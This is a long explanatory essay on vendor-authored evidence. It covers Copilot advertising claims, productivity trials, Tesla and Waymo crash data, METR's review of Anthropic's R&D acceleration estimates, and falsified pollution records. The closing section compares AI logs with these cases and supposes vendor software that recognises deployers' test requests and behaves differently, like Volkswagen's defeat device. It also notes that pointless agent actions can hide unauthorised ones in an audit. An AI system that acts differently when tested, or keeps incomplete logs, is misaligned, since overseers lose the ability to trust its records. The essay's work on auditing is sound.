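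Microsoft is extending assisted hours to agents. Microsoft's roadmap entry *RM570847* (2026) says the Agent 365 dashboard will show the estimated hours agents provide, with general release planned for October 2026. In an example of its existing agent reports, Microsoft credits an agent for human-resources questions with saving 4,400 hours and resolving 73% of sessions. It also reports that requests to the human-resources team fell by 20% as employees used the agent more. The fall in requests is better evidence than the hours, because it measures something the agent was supposed to change. An overseer would still want to know whether employees got correct answers or stopped asking.

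Agents that start work automatically make activity counts easier to inflate, since nobody has to type a prompt. They can also make an audit log harder to use. Suppose a month's log contains 10,000 agent actions, 20 of them unauthorised, and an auditor checks 1,000 at random. The chance of finding at least one unauthorised action is about 88%. If employees chasing a usage target add 40,000 pointless but permitted actions, the chance falls to about 33%, even though the log is still accurate and complete. The extra runs may also do harm, as Amazon's MeshClaw agents could trigger the release of new code and act in other programs.

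## How much can evidence written by the vendor prove?

Vendor-authored evidence is any study, statistic or log that a company produces about its own product. Most buyers can't check it, but in 2025 the National Advertising Division asked Microsoft to support its claims about Copilot. The US advertising industry set up the division in 1971 to review advertisements. It cannot fine anyone, though most companies follow its recommendations.

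### Microsoft defends its Copilot advertising

Microsoft's website told buyers that Copilot could summarise "large amounts of data" and that they only had to reference their source material in a prompt. The National Advertising Division (2025) opened case 7390 on its own initiative and decided that such phrases implied Copilot could handle any file, whatever its type or length. Microsoft's support pages gave limits of 80,000 words for summarising a document and 3,000 for rewriting one, but the advertising claims did not link to those pages.

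Microsoft argued that the limits made no difference to the average user, and offered internal data as evidence. Its customer feedback showed that few customers, large or small, had complained about file limits or asked for higher ones. Its diagnostic events, a form of telemetry, showed that in a typical work week very few uploads failed and Copilot cut very few answers short because a file was too big. The Division accepted this evidence and found that the undisclosed limits did not affect how people used Copilot. Its decision does not include the counts or the dates of the week.

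A lack of complaints was less persuasive on another claim. Microsoft advertised Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data", but Business Chat, the chatbot version, could only write text, which users had to copy into Word or PowerPoint themselves. Microsoft's limited customer feedback showed no sign of confusion about this. The Division still concluded that customers would not necessarily understand the difference, because Microsoft called everything Copilot, and it recommended clear disclosure. The two findings are compatible because people usually notice when an upload fails, while buyers who misunderstand a product have no reason to complain until the misunderstanding causes them trouble.

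The Division also examined Microsoft's claim that "67%, 70%, and 75% of users say they are more productive" over 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks. Microsoft had asked 885 people who used Copilot at work how strongly they agreed with statements about its benefits. The Division objected that the survey measured perceived productivity, and that people who know Copilot is meant to make them productive may answer accordingly. It did not think the word "say" solved the problem, because the exact percentages and time periods made the claim sound like a measurement. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

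That reasoning is disputable, because a survey is the right way to find out what users say. The rising percentages are a bigger problem. Microsoft grouped its respondents by how long they had used Copilot, and people who dislike a tool tend to stop using it. If 67 of 100 new users feel more productive and 11 of the other 33 stop using Copilot, then 67 of the remaining 89 feel more productive, and the figure rises from 67% to 75% without anyone changing their mind.

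During the inquiry Microsoft permanently withdrew five other claims:

- Copilot users completed everyday tasks 29% faster.
- They wrote a first draft 43% faster.
- Copilot saved 420 hours a day.
- 71% of users said it saved them time on mundane tasks.
- Customers could expect a return on investment of 112% to 457% over three years.

Microsoft said it had removed some of its Copilot claims in the ordinary course of business, so the National Advertising Division did not judge whether they were true. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025), the public summary of the case, mentions these claims but doesn't list them. In its reply, Microsoft welcomed the Division's recognition of its "robust and objective evidence" about what Copilot can do. It disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing and implied claims, but agreed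 to follow the recommendations.

### What a low count of failures can show

Microsoft's diagnostic events were relevant evidence that only Microsoft could have supplied. If employees had regularly given Copilot files that were too long, and the software recorded each failure, a week of telemetry from many customers should have shown it. The count was also better evidence than the survey because it recorded what people did.

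But a count of failed attempts leaves out people who have stopped trying. If a company has 200 lawyers whose contracts are too long for Copilot to rewrite, and each lawyer tries once in the first week, Copilot records 200 failures. A month later, 190 of them might be splitting contracts by hand or working without Copilot. The weekly count would then be 10, even though the limit still affects all 200. The count also leaves out companies that read the support pages and decided not to buy Copilot.

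An average can also hide problems concentrated in one group. Two hundred failures among 100,000 requests is only 0.2%, but if they all come from the legal department, the product may be nearly useless there. Similarly, results from a typical work week may not show how well the product works when the finance department is preparing the annual report.

The count also depends on the software recording failures reliably. Most of the attempts that SWE-agent, the research harness Dai and colleagues tested, discarded were failures. A deployer could check Copilot by giving it files of known length, some over the limit, and asking Microsoft how many failure events it received. The deployer could also ask employees who rarely use Copilot why.

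Microsoft supplied the data and wanted the count to be low, but nothing in the decision suggests that it picked a favourable week or left out failures.

### Copilot in government offices

Outside evaluations of Copilot can report larger time savings than Microsoft does. In a 2023 survey of its early customers, Microsoft reported an average saving of 14 minutes a day. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports that 20,000 UK civil servants with access to Copilot in the last three months of 2024 estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. The government had no licences to sell, yet its figure was nearly twice Microsoft's. However, both figures are users' own estimates, and the civil servants used a later version of Copilot. The government was also keen to adopt AI, so it was not a neutral judge either.

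The UK's Department for Business and Trade (2025) was more sceptical after a trial with 1,000 licences over the same months. It used diaries and interviews, and watched people do set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails a little faster and better than colleagues without it. They made PowerPoint slides faster but worse, and their Excel analysis was slower and less accurate. Most users were satisfied, but the department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. The two British evaluations differed mainly in what they measured, since an employee can honestly report saving 26 minutes without the department producing anything more.

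Some of the most careful evidence comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at Microsoft. They gave Copilot to randomly chosen workers in a six-month experiment covering 7,137 people at 66 companies, and used Microsoft's telemetry to see what changed. In the second half of the experiment, workers who used Copilot spent about two hours a week less on email, but the researchers found no other shift in the amount or mix of work that people did. The result is useful but modest, and much less flattering than a projected return of up to 457%. Random assignment stopped keen employees from selecting themselves, so the telemetry could support a conclusion about cause, although readers still have to trust Microsoft's records of the time spent.

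### Two experiments on programmers

Vendor and outside findings seem to differ most in programming. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells a separate assistant for programmers called GitHub Copilot. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022 for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those randomly given the assistant took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took. The study was small, so the true saving could plausibly have been anywhere from 21% to 89%.

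METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result three years later. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large public software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks with AI took 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. This strongly supports the Division's distinction between perceived and actual productivity.

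A third study shows how much the time saved depends on the task. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024) gave GitHub Copilot to randomly chosen programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in experiments covering 4,867 people doing their normal jobs. Those with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, equivalent to 21% less time per task. Microsoft employees took part in this research too, but the estimated saving was less than half of GitHub's earlier figure.

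METR's estimate changed as the tools improved. In February 2026 it published results from a repeat of its experiment with later models. Ten programmers from the first study now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones finished 4% faster, although neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought these figures were probably too low, because many programmers had refused to take part or had held back some of their tasks rather than work without AI.

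| Experiment | People | Work | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | One small program, written from scratch | 56% less |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | 4,867 employees | Their normal jobs | About 21% less |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced programmers | Projects they knew well | 19% more |
| METR, from late 2025 | 10 of the same 16 | Similar projects | 18% less |

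Estimates from teams that included Microsoft staff differ by 35 percentage points, and METR's estimates differ by 37 for many of the same people. These gaps show that tasks, users and dates can produce differences of this size without a change of sponsor, though they can't simply be subtracted from the 75 points between the GitHub study and METR's first one. A newcomer writing a standard program from scratch has much more to gain from suggested code than someone who has maintained a project for five years and must meet its standards.

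Sponsorship could still affect the choice of task. A vendor has a reason to test its product on tasks that suit it, and the web server was one. That task was also easy to mark automatically, which is a good reason for any researcher to choose it. No two of these studies differed only in their sponsor, so they can't show how much difference sponsorship made.

All four describe obsolete tools. AI agents can now finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, so none of these figures is a reasonable estimate of what AI does for programmers today.

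In a post about a survey of AI use, METR (2026) discussed the trade-offs between research methods. Randomised trials are well controlled but expensive, and their results can be hard to translate into the quantity people care about. Observational data, which includes most product telemetry, is cheap and covers many kinds of work, but is prone to self-selection. In surveys, people find it hard to answer complex questions about quantities accurately. A vendor usually has far more observational data than anyone else, so it can easily publish an impressive number that provides little evidence about cause.

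### Tesla, Waymo and the federal crash reports

Company telemetry has served both sales and oversight for longer in cars than in AI. Tesla collects data from its cars about crashes and distances driven, and uses it in published safety figures and in the reports it must send to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

For the last quarter of 2020, Tesla reported one crash per 3.45 million miles with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. It compared this with a US average of one per 484,000 miles, which makes Autopilot look about seven times safer. But Tesla counted a crash only if it set off an airbag or another restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, while the US average included minor crashes reported to the police. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it noted that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. On that basis, the average US car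 has a crash with an airbag about every 2.7 million miles (484,000 ÷ 0.18), which reduces Autopilot's advantage from a factor of seven to about 1.3.

The factor should be somewhat higher than 1.3 because Tesla also counted crashes that set off only other restraints. But it should also be adjusted down because drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, found that accounting for road type and drivers' ages greatly reduced the apparent benefit. In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for highways and other roads, with a fuller explanation of its method. This answers part of the criticism, but outsiders still don't have the list of crashes used to calculate the rates.

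Tesla's count can also miss crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla did not know of every crash involving Autopilot, or even every severe one, because a car may have no mobile signal or its antenna may break on impact. The missing crashes make Autopilot look safer, which helps Tesla commercially. Broken antennas are enough to explain the gap, and NHTSA did not accuse Tesla of creating it to improve its figures.

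Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes much more. It reports its mileage by city and offers a downloadable list of crashes, including the numbers that link them to the federal reports. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities. They found that Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, although the estimate is very uncertain because such crashes were rare.

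Because Waymo explains its method, an outsider can change an assumption and recalculate the result. The company assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human crash rate to allow for this. It then finds that its cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Someone who rejects the adjustment can divide Waymo's relative crash rate of 20% by 0.68, which gives 29%, or 71% fewer crashes, so most of the benefit remains.

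Insurance claims give outsiders a partial check on Waymo's crashes, but not on its mileage, which comes from Waymo's own records. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo helped write that study, but people who want compensation have a strong reason to file a claim, whatever Waymo's logs contain.

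Since 2021, the federal regulator NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, a wider window than the five seconds used in Tesla's safety figures.

| | Tesla's quarterly figures | Waymo's published data | Federal crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | Miles per crash, without the totals | Total miles, by city | None |
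| What counts as a crash | A restraint deployed | Several levels, from any injury to serious injury | Mostly severe crashes for driver assistance, and many minor ones for driverless cars |
| What outsiders can recompute | Almost nothing | Crash rates, if they accept the mileage | Numbers of reported crashes |

The federal crash reports don't include mileage, so they can't show which system is safest. They may also make companies with good telemetry look worse, because those companies learn of more of their crashes. In NHTSA's first release, covering ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla had many cars using such a system, but it also learned of crashes automatically, while some other carmakers relied on customers to tell them.

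The companies still write the federal reports themselves. Tesla marks its crash descriptions as confidential, so the public versions omit them, whereas Waymo's are readable. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry because Tesla had submitted many reports months late, although the rules allowed only a few days. Tesla blamed a data collection fault, which it said it had fixed. Regulators could detect the delay because the reports gave each crash's date, and they had legal power to demand an explanation. A buyer reading a safety page has neither those dates nor that power.

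### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

AI companies also publish estimates about themselves that outsiders use to judge danger, such as how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for this speedup. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. It therefore matters whether the company estimates its acceleration at above or below a factor of two.

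In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

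The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's best guess. But 1.97 and 2 are indistinguishable when the uncertainty is this large, and the difference mattered only because the threshold was 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

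METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited, among other evidence, a survey of its staff's use of models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

METR then made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, examined internal data and held about 15 interviews from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if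 the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or method. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

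Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, but much less sure of the 80% figure.

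In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic had also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, pointed out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the code was as good as before, Kwa still found that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output.

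A twelvefold gain in personal speed could be compatible with a twofold gain in progress. In Cotra's simple model, progress comes from computing power and better methods. If computing power normally provides 40% of progress and methods 60%, doubling the total without extra computing power requires the contribution of methods to rise from 60 to 160, or about 2.7 times. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by 2.7 squared, or about 7 times. Cotra adds an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find and reaches roughly 10, close to the staff's answer. But the result is sensitive to the model's assumptions, and if labour accounts for 70% of the search for methods, the 7 falls to about 4. The match with the poll is therefore weak confirmation, particularly since METR's earlier trial found that programmers could misjudge even whether AI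 was helping them.

Readers cannot fully check METR's own reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, notes that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are missing, and Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of what might slow further progress is too. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive.

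Anthropic has said that it withheld this evidence for a commercial reason, but that reason was to protect its methods from competitors, which is different from wanting to make the results look better. It is also unclear which result Anthropic would prefer, since rapid progress impresses investors but crossing a safety threshold brings scrutiny. Anthropic let METR publish conclusions that were less comfortable for the company than its own August wording. That same week, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

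Anthropic did not control METR's methods or conclusions, but it did supply the data. According to Brinsa, METR worked from the company's records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. METR could therefore catch a misleading interpretation of the records, as it did with the factor of 1.97, but it had little chance of noticing a benchmark score that Anthropic had recorded wrongly or left out.

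## What does self-reported pollution data show about such records?

Factories, carmakers and local governments often write the records that regulators use to judge them, mainly because there are too few inspectors. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board in western India oversees about 20,000 plants and cannot monitor them all constantly, so it relies partly on private auditors whom the dirtier plants must hire. China requires thousands of factories to measure their own emissions and upload the results every hour. Carmakers run most of the official tests on their own models. In the United States, state and local agencies operate many of the monitors that decide whether their own counties meet federal air limits.

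Gujarat's plants, US counties, Chinese city leaders and Volkswagen all gain from low pollution readings. In the year before researchers studied Gujarat's audits, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off. A US county that breaks the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads, and a Chinese city leader's promotion depends partly on air quality. The plants, counties and city leaders mostly want to avoid a penalty, while Volkswagen also wanted to sell cars. An AI vendor usually wants to win a sale.

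Researchers can measure polluted air without the polluter's help, so they can sometimes tell how inaccurate a self-reported record is, and why. Someone may have falsified the readings, or the readings may be genuine but the polluter emitted less while the instrument was running. The record may also be an honest estimate, made without measurements, that relied on a poor emission factor, which is the average amount of pollution that an inventory assigns to each machine or site.

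### Volkswagen's software recognised the official test

Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars in the United States as "clean diesel". To sell them, it had to show that they met the limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. In the official laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds.

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests by checking the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen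 Violations*. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) put the number of cars at nearly half a million.

The laboratory's readings were accurate, but the car behaved differently on the road, so even signed, unaltered copies of every test result would have misled a buyer.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, found the gap by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them in California. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted the truth in September 2015 after regulators refused to approve its next models. The EPA then told all carmakers that it would add tests designed to look for such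 software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

The Volkswagen case includes proof of motive, which the AI cases lack. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, it admitted that supervisors had chosen to use software to cheat emissions tests after realising they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American limit and still attracted enough customers.

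### Who chose and paid the auditor in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with Gujarat's regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that seemed to need a yearly audit. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already included safeguards, such as a limit of three consecutive years with one audit firm and the threat of losing certification.

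Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half the plants for a different system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

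Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked some of the plants that had kept the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit.

| | Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | Engineers' readings in the same range |
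|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Assigned auditor, paid centrally | 39% | 14% |

The engineers' readings did not cluster just under the limit, which counts against two innocent explanations for why the reported readings did. If plants cleaned their smoke only as much as the law demands, or if the regulator had set the limit to suit them, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

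Low fees probably contributed to the false readings, along with the auditors' wish to please their clients. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably didn't take a complete set of measurements. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, as we would expect if auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring.

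Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

The new system also reduced plants' average pollution, measured six months after the last audits. The reductions seem to have come from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

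The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, and thought some of these changes would fail alone. For example, a plant could still bribe a centrally paid auditor if nobody rechecked the work. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant under the new system, so this comparison between years is weaker evidence than the experiment's main comparison.

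India adopted national rules for environmental audits in August 2025. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, the rules assign auditors at random and bar anyone with financial or family ties to the project. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a pooled fund to pay auditors, so that companies do not pay them directly. Two law students add in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audit reports and that a government officer's finding overrides the auditor's.

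### Chinese monitors and satellite readings

Satellites can check records over a much larger area, though less precisely. In July 2014 China cut its sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the readings that plants uploaded with satellite measurements of the air around them.

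Under the milder limit, plants reported a fall in sulphur dioxide of about 33%, and the satellite showed a fall of 21%. The two figures need not match exactly, since the satellite also detects sulphur dioxide from other sources. Under the strict limit, plants reported a fall of 51%, but the satellite showed no change. If it had detected the same share of the reported fall as it did under the milder limit, it would have shown a drop of around 30%, well outside the margin of error.

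Karplus and colleagues considered misreporting plausible but did not prove it. Plants may have falsified readings or left out bad hours. They may also have moved production to boilers without monitors, in which case every uploaded reading could be true. Two further facts suggest misreporting. Plants in the strict regions reported much better compliance after gaps in their data, which averaged 19 days, while plants elsewhere did not. The penalties for falsifying data had also been lower than those for exceeding the limit.

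Other evidence counts against widespread cheating. About half the hourly readings in the strict regions still exceeded the new limit, so many plants were reporting their own violations. The satellite comparison for those regions is also small, with 190 monthly observations from perhaps seven or eight plants.

Chinese city governments could change the numbers more easily, because they collected air readings and sent them to the central government without an outside check. From 2012 China connected the monitoring stations to a system that transmitted readings in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied readings from 654 stations in 123 cities before and after the day of the change. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine dust, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre and stayed higher. The average afterwards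 was about 100, so the cities had in effect been reporting about 65.

The stations measured PM10 with the same equipment before and after, and satellites showed no sudden change in the air, so the likely cause is how the data were handled. Some of the rise may have come from a new rule that a daily average must include at least 20 hours of readings, up from 12. Under the old rule, a city could leave out the 12 dirtiest hours of the day without altering any readings. The problem also varied by city, with statistically significant underreporting in 33 of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could analyse separately.

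Automation did not stop people from interfering with the instruments. Officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an some stuffed cotton into them. In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself.

City governments could still pay these firms for other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that after the reform, the chance that a city gave its monitoring firm a contract in a given quarter rose by about 17 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed such a contract, the firm's stations reported cleaner air, but satellites showed no improvement. Officials also took fewer actions against polluters near the stations.

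The extra contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, and reported pollution fell. Cities might have hired the firm because it already had staff nearby, but that does not explain either finding. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that these contracts undid 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities that signed them. Paying the monitor centrally therefore protects the record only if the monitored party cannot become its customer in some other way.

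### Cleaner air on monitored days

A record can mislead even if every reading is genuine, because people may know when the instrument will run. Many American monitors collect particulates only once every six days, because daily sampling costs about twice as much. The EPA publishes the sampling dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

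Around 1,193 monitoring sites, the air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. The difference is small, but hardly anything else repeats every six days, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. The gap disappeared after a monitor closed, and Zou found none around monitors that ran daily. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's particulate level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre.

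A 7% gap could change whether a county passes. Suppose a county's air averages 16 micrograms on unmonitored days and 14.95 on monitored ones. It passes with an official average of 14.95, but its true average is about 15.8.

Zou found some evidence of how local governments might do this. They were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings probably explain only a small part of the gap. Where monitors ran every three days, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests that more frequent sampling greatly reduces the problem.

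Agencies can also log selectively by switching a monitor off when they expect bad air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) checked whether monitors stopped working on days when the same local governments issued pollution warnings based on their own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with suspiciously timed outages in 14 metropolitan areas.

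### Methane estimates that miss the largest leaks

Official methane inventories can be badly wrong even if nobody cheats. Measuring every well and pipeline would be expensive, so an inventory typically multiplies the number of sites or machines by an emission factor. This works badly when a few sites cause most of the pollution. Suppose 990 of 1,000 gas wells leak 1 kilogram an hour and the other 10 leak 300 each. The true total is 3,990 kilograms an hour. Someone who measures 20 wells at random has about an 82% chance of missing all ten large leaks, and would then estimate a total of 1,000 kilograms an hour.

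Surveys have found higher methane emissions than official figures show. *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) estimated emissions about 60% above the EPA's inventory, probably because the inventory's methods missed leaks from malfunctioning equipment. Sherwin and colleagues (2024) combined nearly a million aircraft measurements from six US regions and found that about 3% of the gas produced was escaping, roughly three times the government's estimate. In most of their surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of the emissions from wells. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that global methane emissions from energy were about 80% above the total that countries had reported to the United Nations.

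Gas companies benefit from low emissions estimates, so they have a commercial interest in the gap between estimated and actual emissions. But the EPA chose many of the emission factors, and an average that misses rare leaks is enough to explain a large error. Companies also have a reason to limit leaks, since they lose gas they could have sold.

### Which lessons apply to AI logs?

The Volkswagen case applies almost directly to AI, because the defeat device was software. If a deployer's known test requests come from a new account at midnight and follow a published script, the vendor's software could recognise them and handle them differently. This could happen without any dishonesty by the vendor, since a new account may have different default settings. The deployer can avoid the problem more easily than a car regulator can, by hiding the test requests among employees' real work.

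Suspicious patterns are harder to use. A customer could compare the dates when logging failed with the dates when employees complained about the AI, much as Mu and colleagues compared shutdowns with pollution warnings. But an overloaded server might cause both the missing records and the errors behind the complaints. A customer with three logging failures a year also has too little data to tell a pattern from coincidence. A regulator or insurer with records from hundreds of customers would have a better chance. It might look first at vendors whose contracts penalise them for exceeding a set failure rate, since the distortions in the Chinese and American pollution data were largest where a limit was hard to meet.

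Automatic transmission helps AI buyers less than it helped China's government, which used it to stop officials from changing or dropping readings before sending them. Most AI logs are already automatic, so the remaining risk is more like the cotton in the sensor, which distorted the readings before they were recorded. If a harness discards failed tool calls, as SWE-agent did, sending its log to the customer immediately will not recover them.

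The evidence on payment probably applies to anyone a vendor hires to check its logs, since that auditor also wants to be hired again. Rechecking is harder for AI logs than for pollution. Gujarat's engineers typically returned ten days after the auditor and could still learn something, because a textile plant burns fuel every day. But if an AI agent deletes a client's folder, an inspector who arrives ten days later can't observe the deletion. Someone other than the vendor, a second writer, has to record the event when it happens.

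Value reports use multipliers much like emission factors, such as the six minutes that Microsoft credits for each draft. The methane surveys suggest looking for rare failures that take a long time to fix, which such an average would miss. One bad contract that takes lawyers 60 hours to correct would outweigh the 50 hours credited to 500 drafts. There is more reason to suspect Microsoft's multiplier than a methane emission factor, because Microsoft chose it for its own product.

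All these comparisons depend on something that can be measured from outside. Sulphur dioxide leaves a chimney whether or not the plant's monitor is working. Some AI events also leave evidence outside the vendor's systems. An email passes through the deployer's mail gateway, a payment appears on a bank statement, and a changed file may leave an earlier version in the deployer's storage. But if an assistant opens a confidential file on the vendor's servers and uses it in an answer, the vendor's log may be the only record of the access. The same is true when an agent tries something forbidden and a check inside the vendor's software stops it.

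Network traffic and bills can show that an AI system was busy at a certain time. Like satellite readings, they can show that a log is incomplete, but not what is missing from it. Even for pollution, outside measurements can check only some records. Karplus and colleagues compared a power plant's own readings with the satellite's only if the plant made up at least half of the generating capacity in its area, and only 16% of the plants in the Chinese data did.

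## What does company sponsorship of clinical trials show?

Researchers usually have to test a drug by giving it to randomly chosen patients and comparing them with others, because some patients recover without treatment and others get worse despite it. Outsiders can't do this remotely, whereas they can check a power plant by satellite. The company that hopes to sell the drug usually pays for the trial and holds the data.

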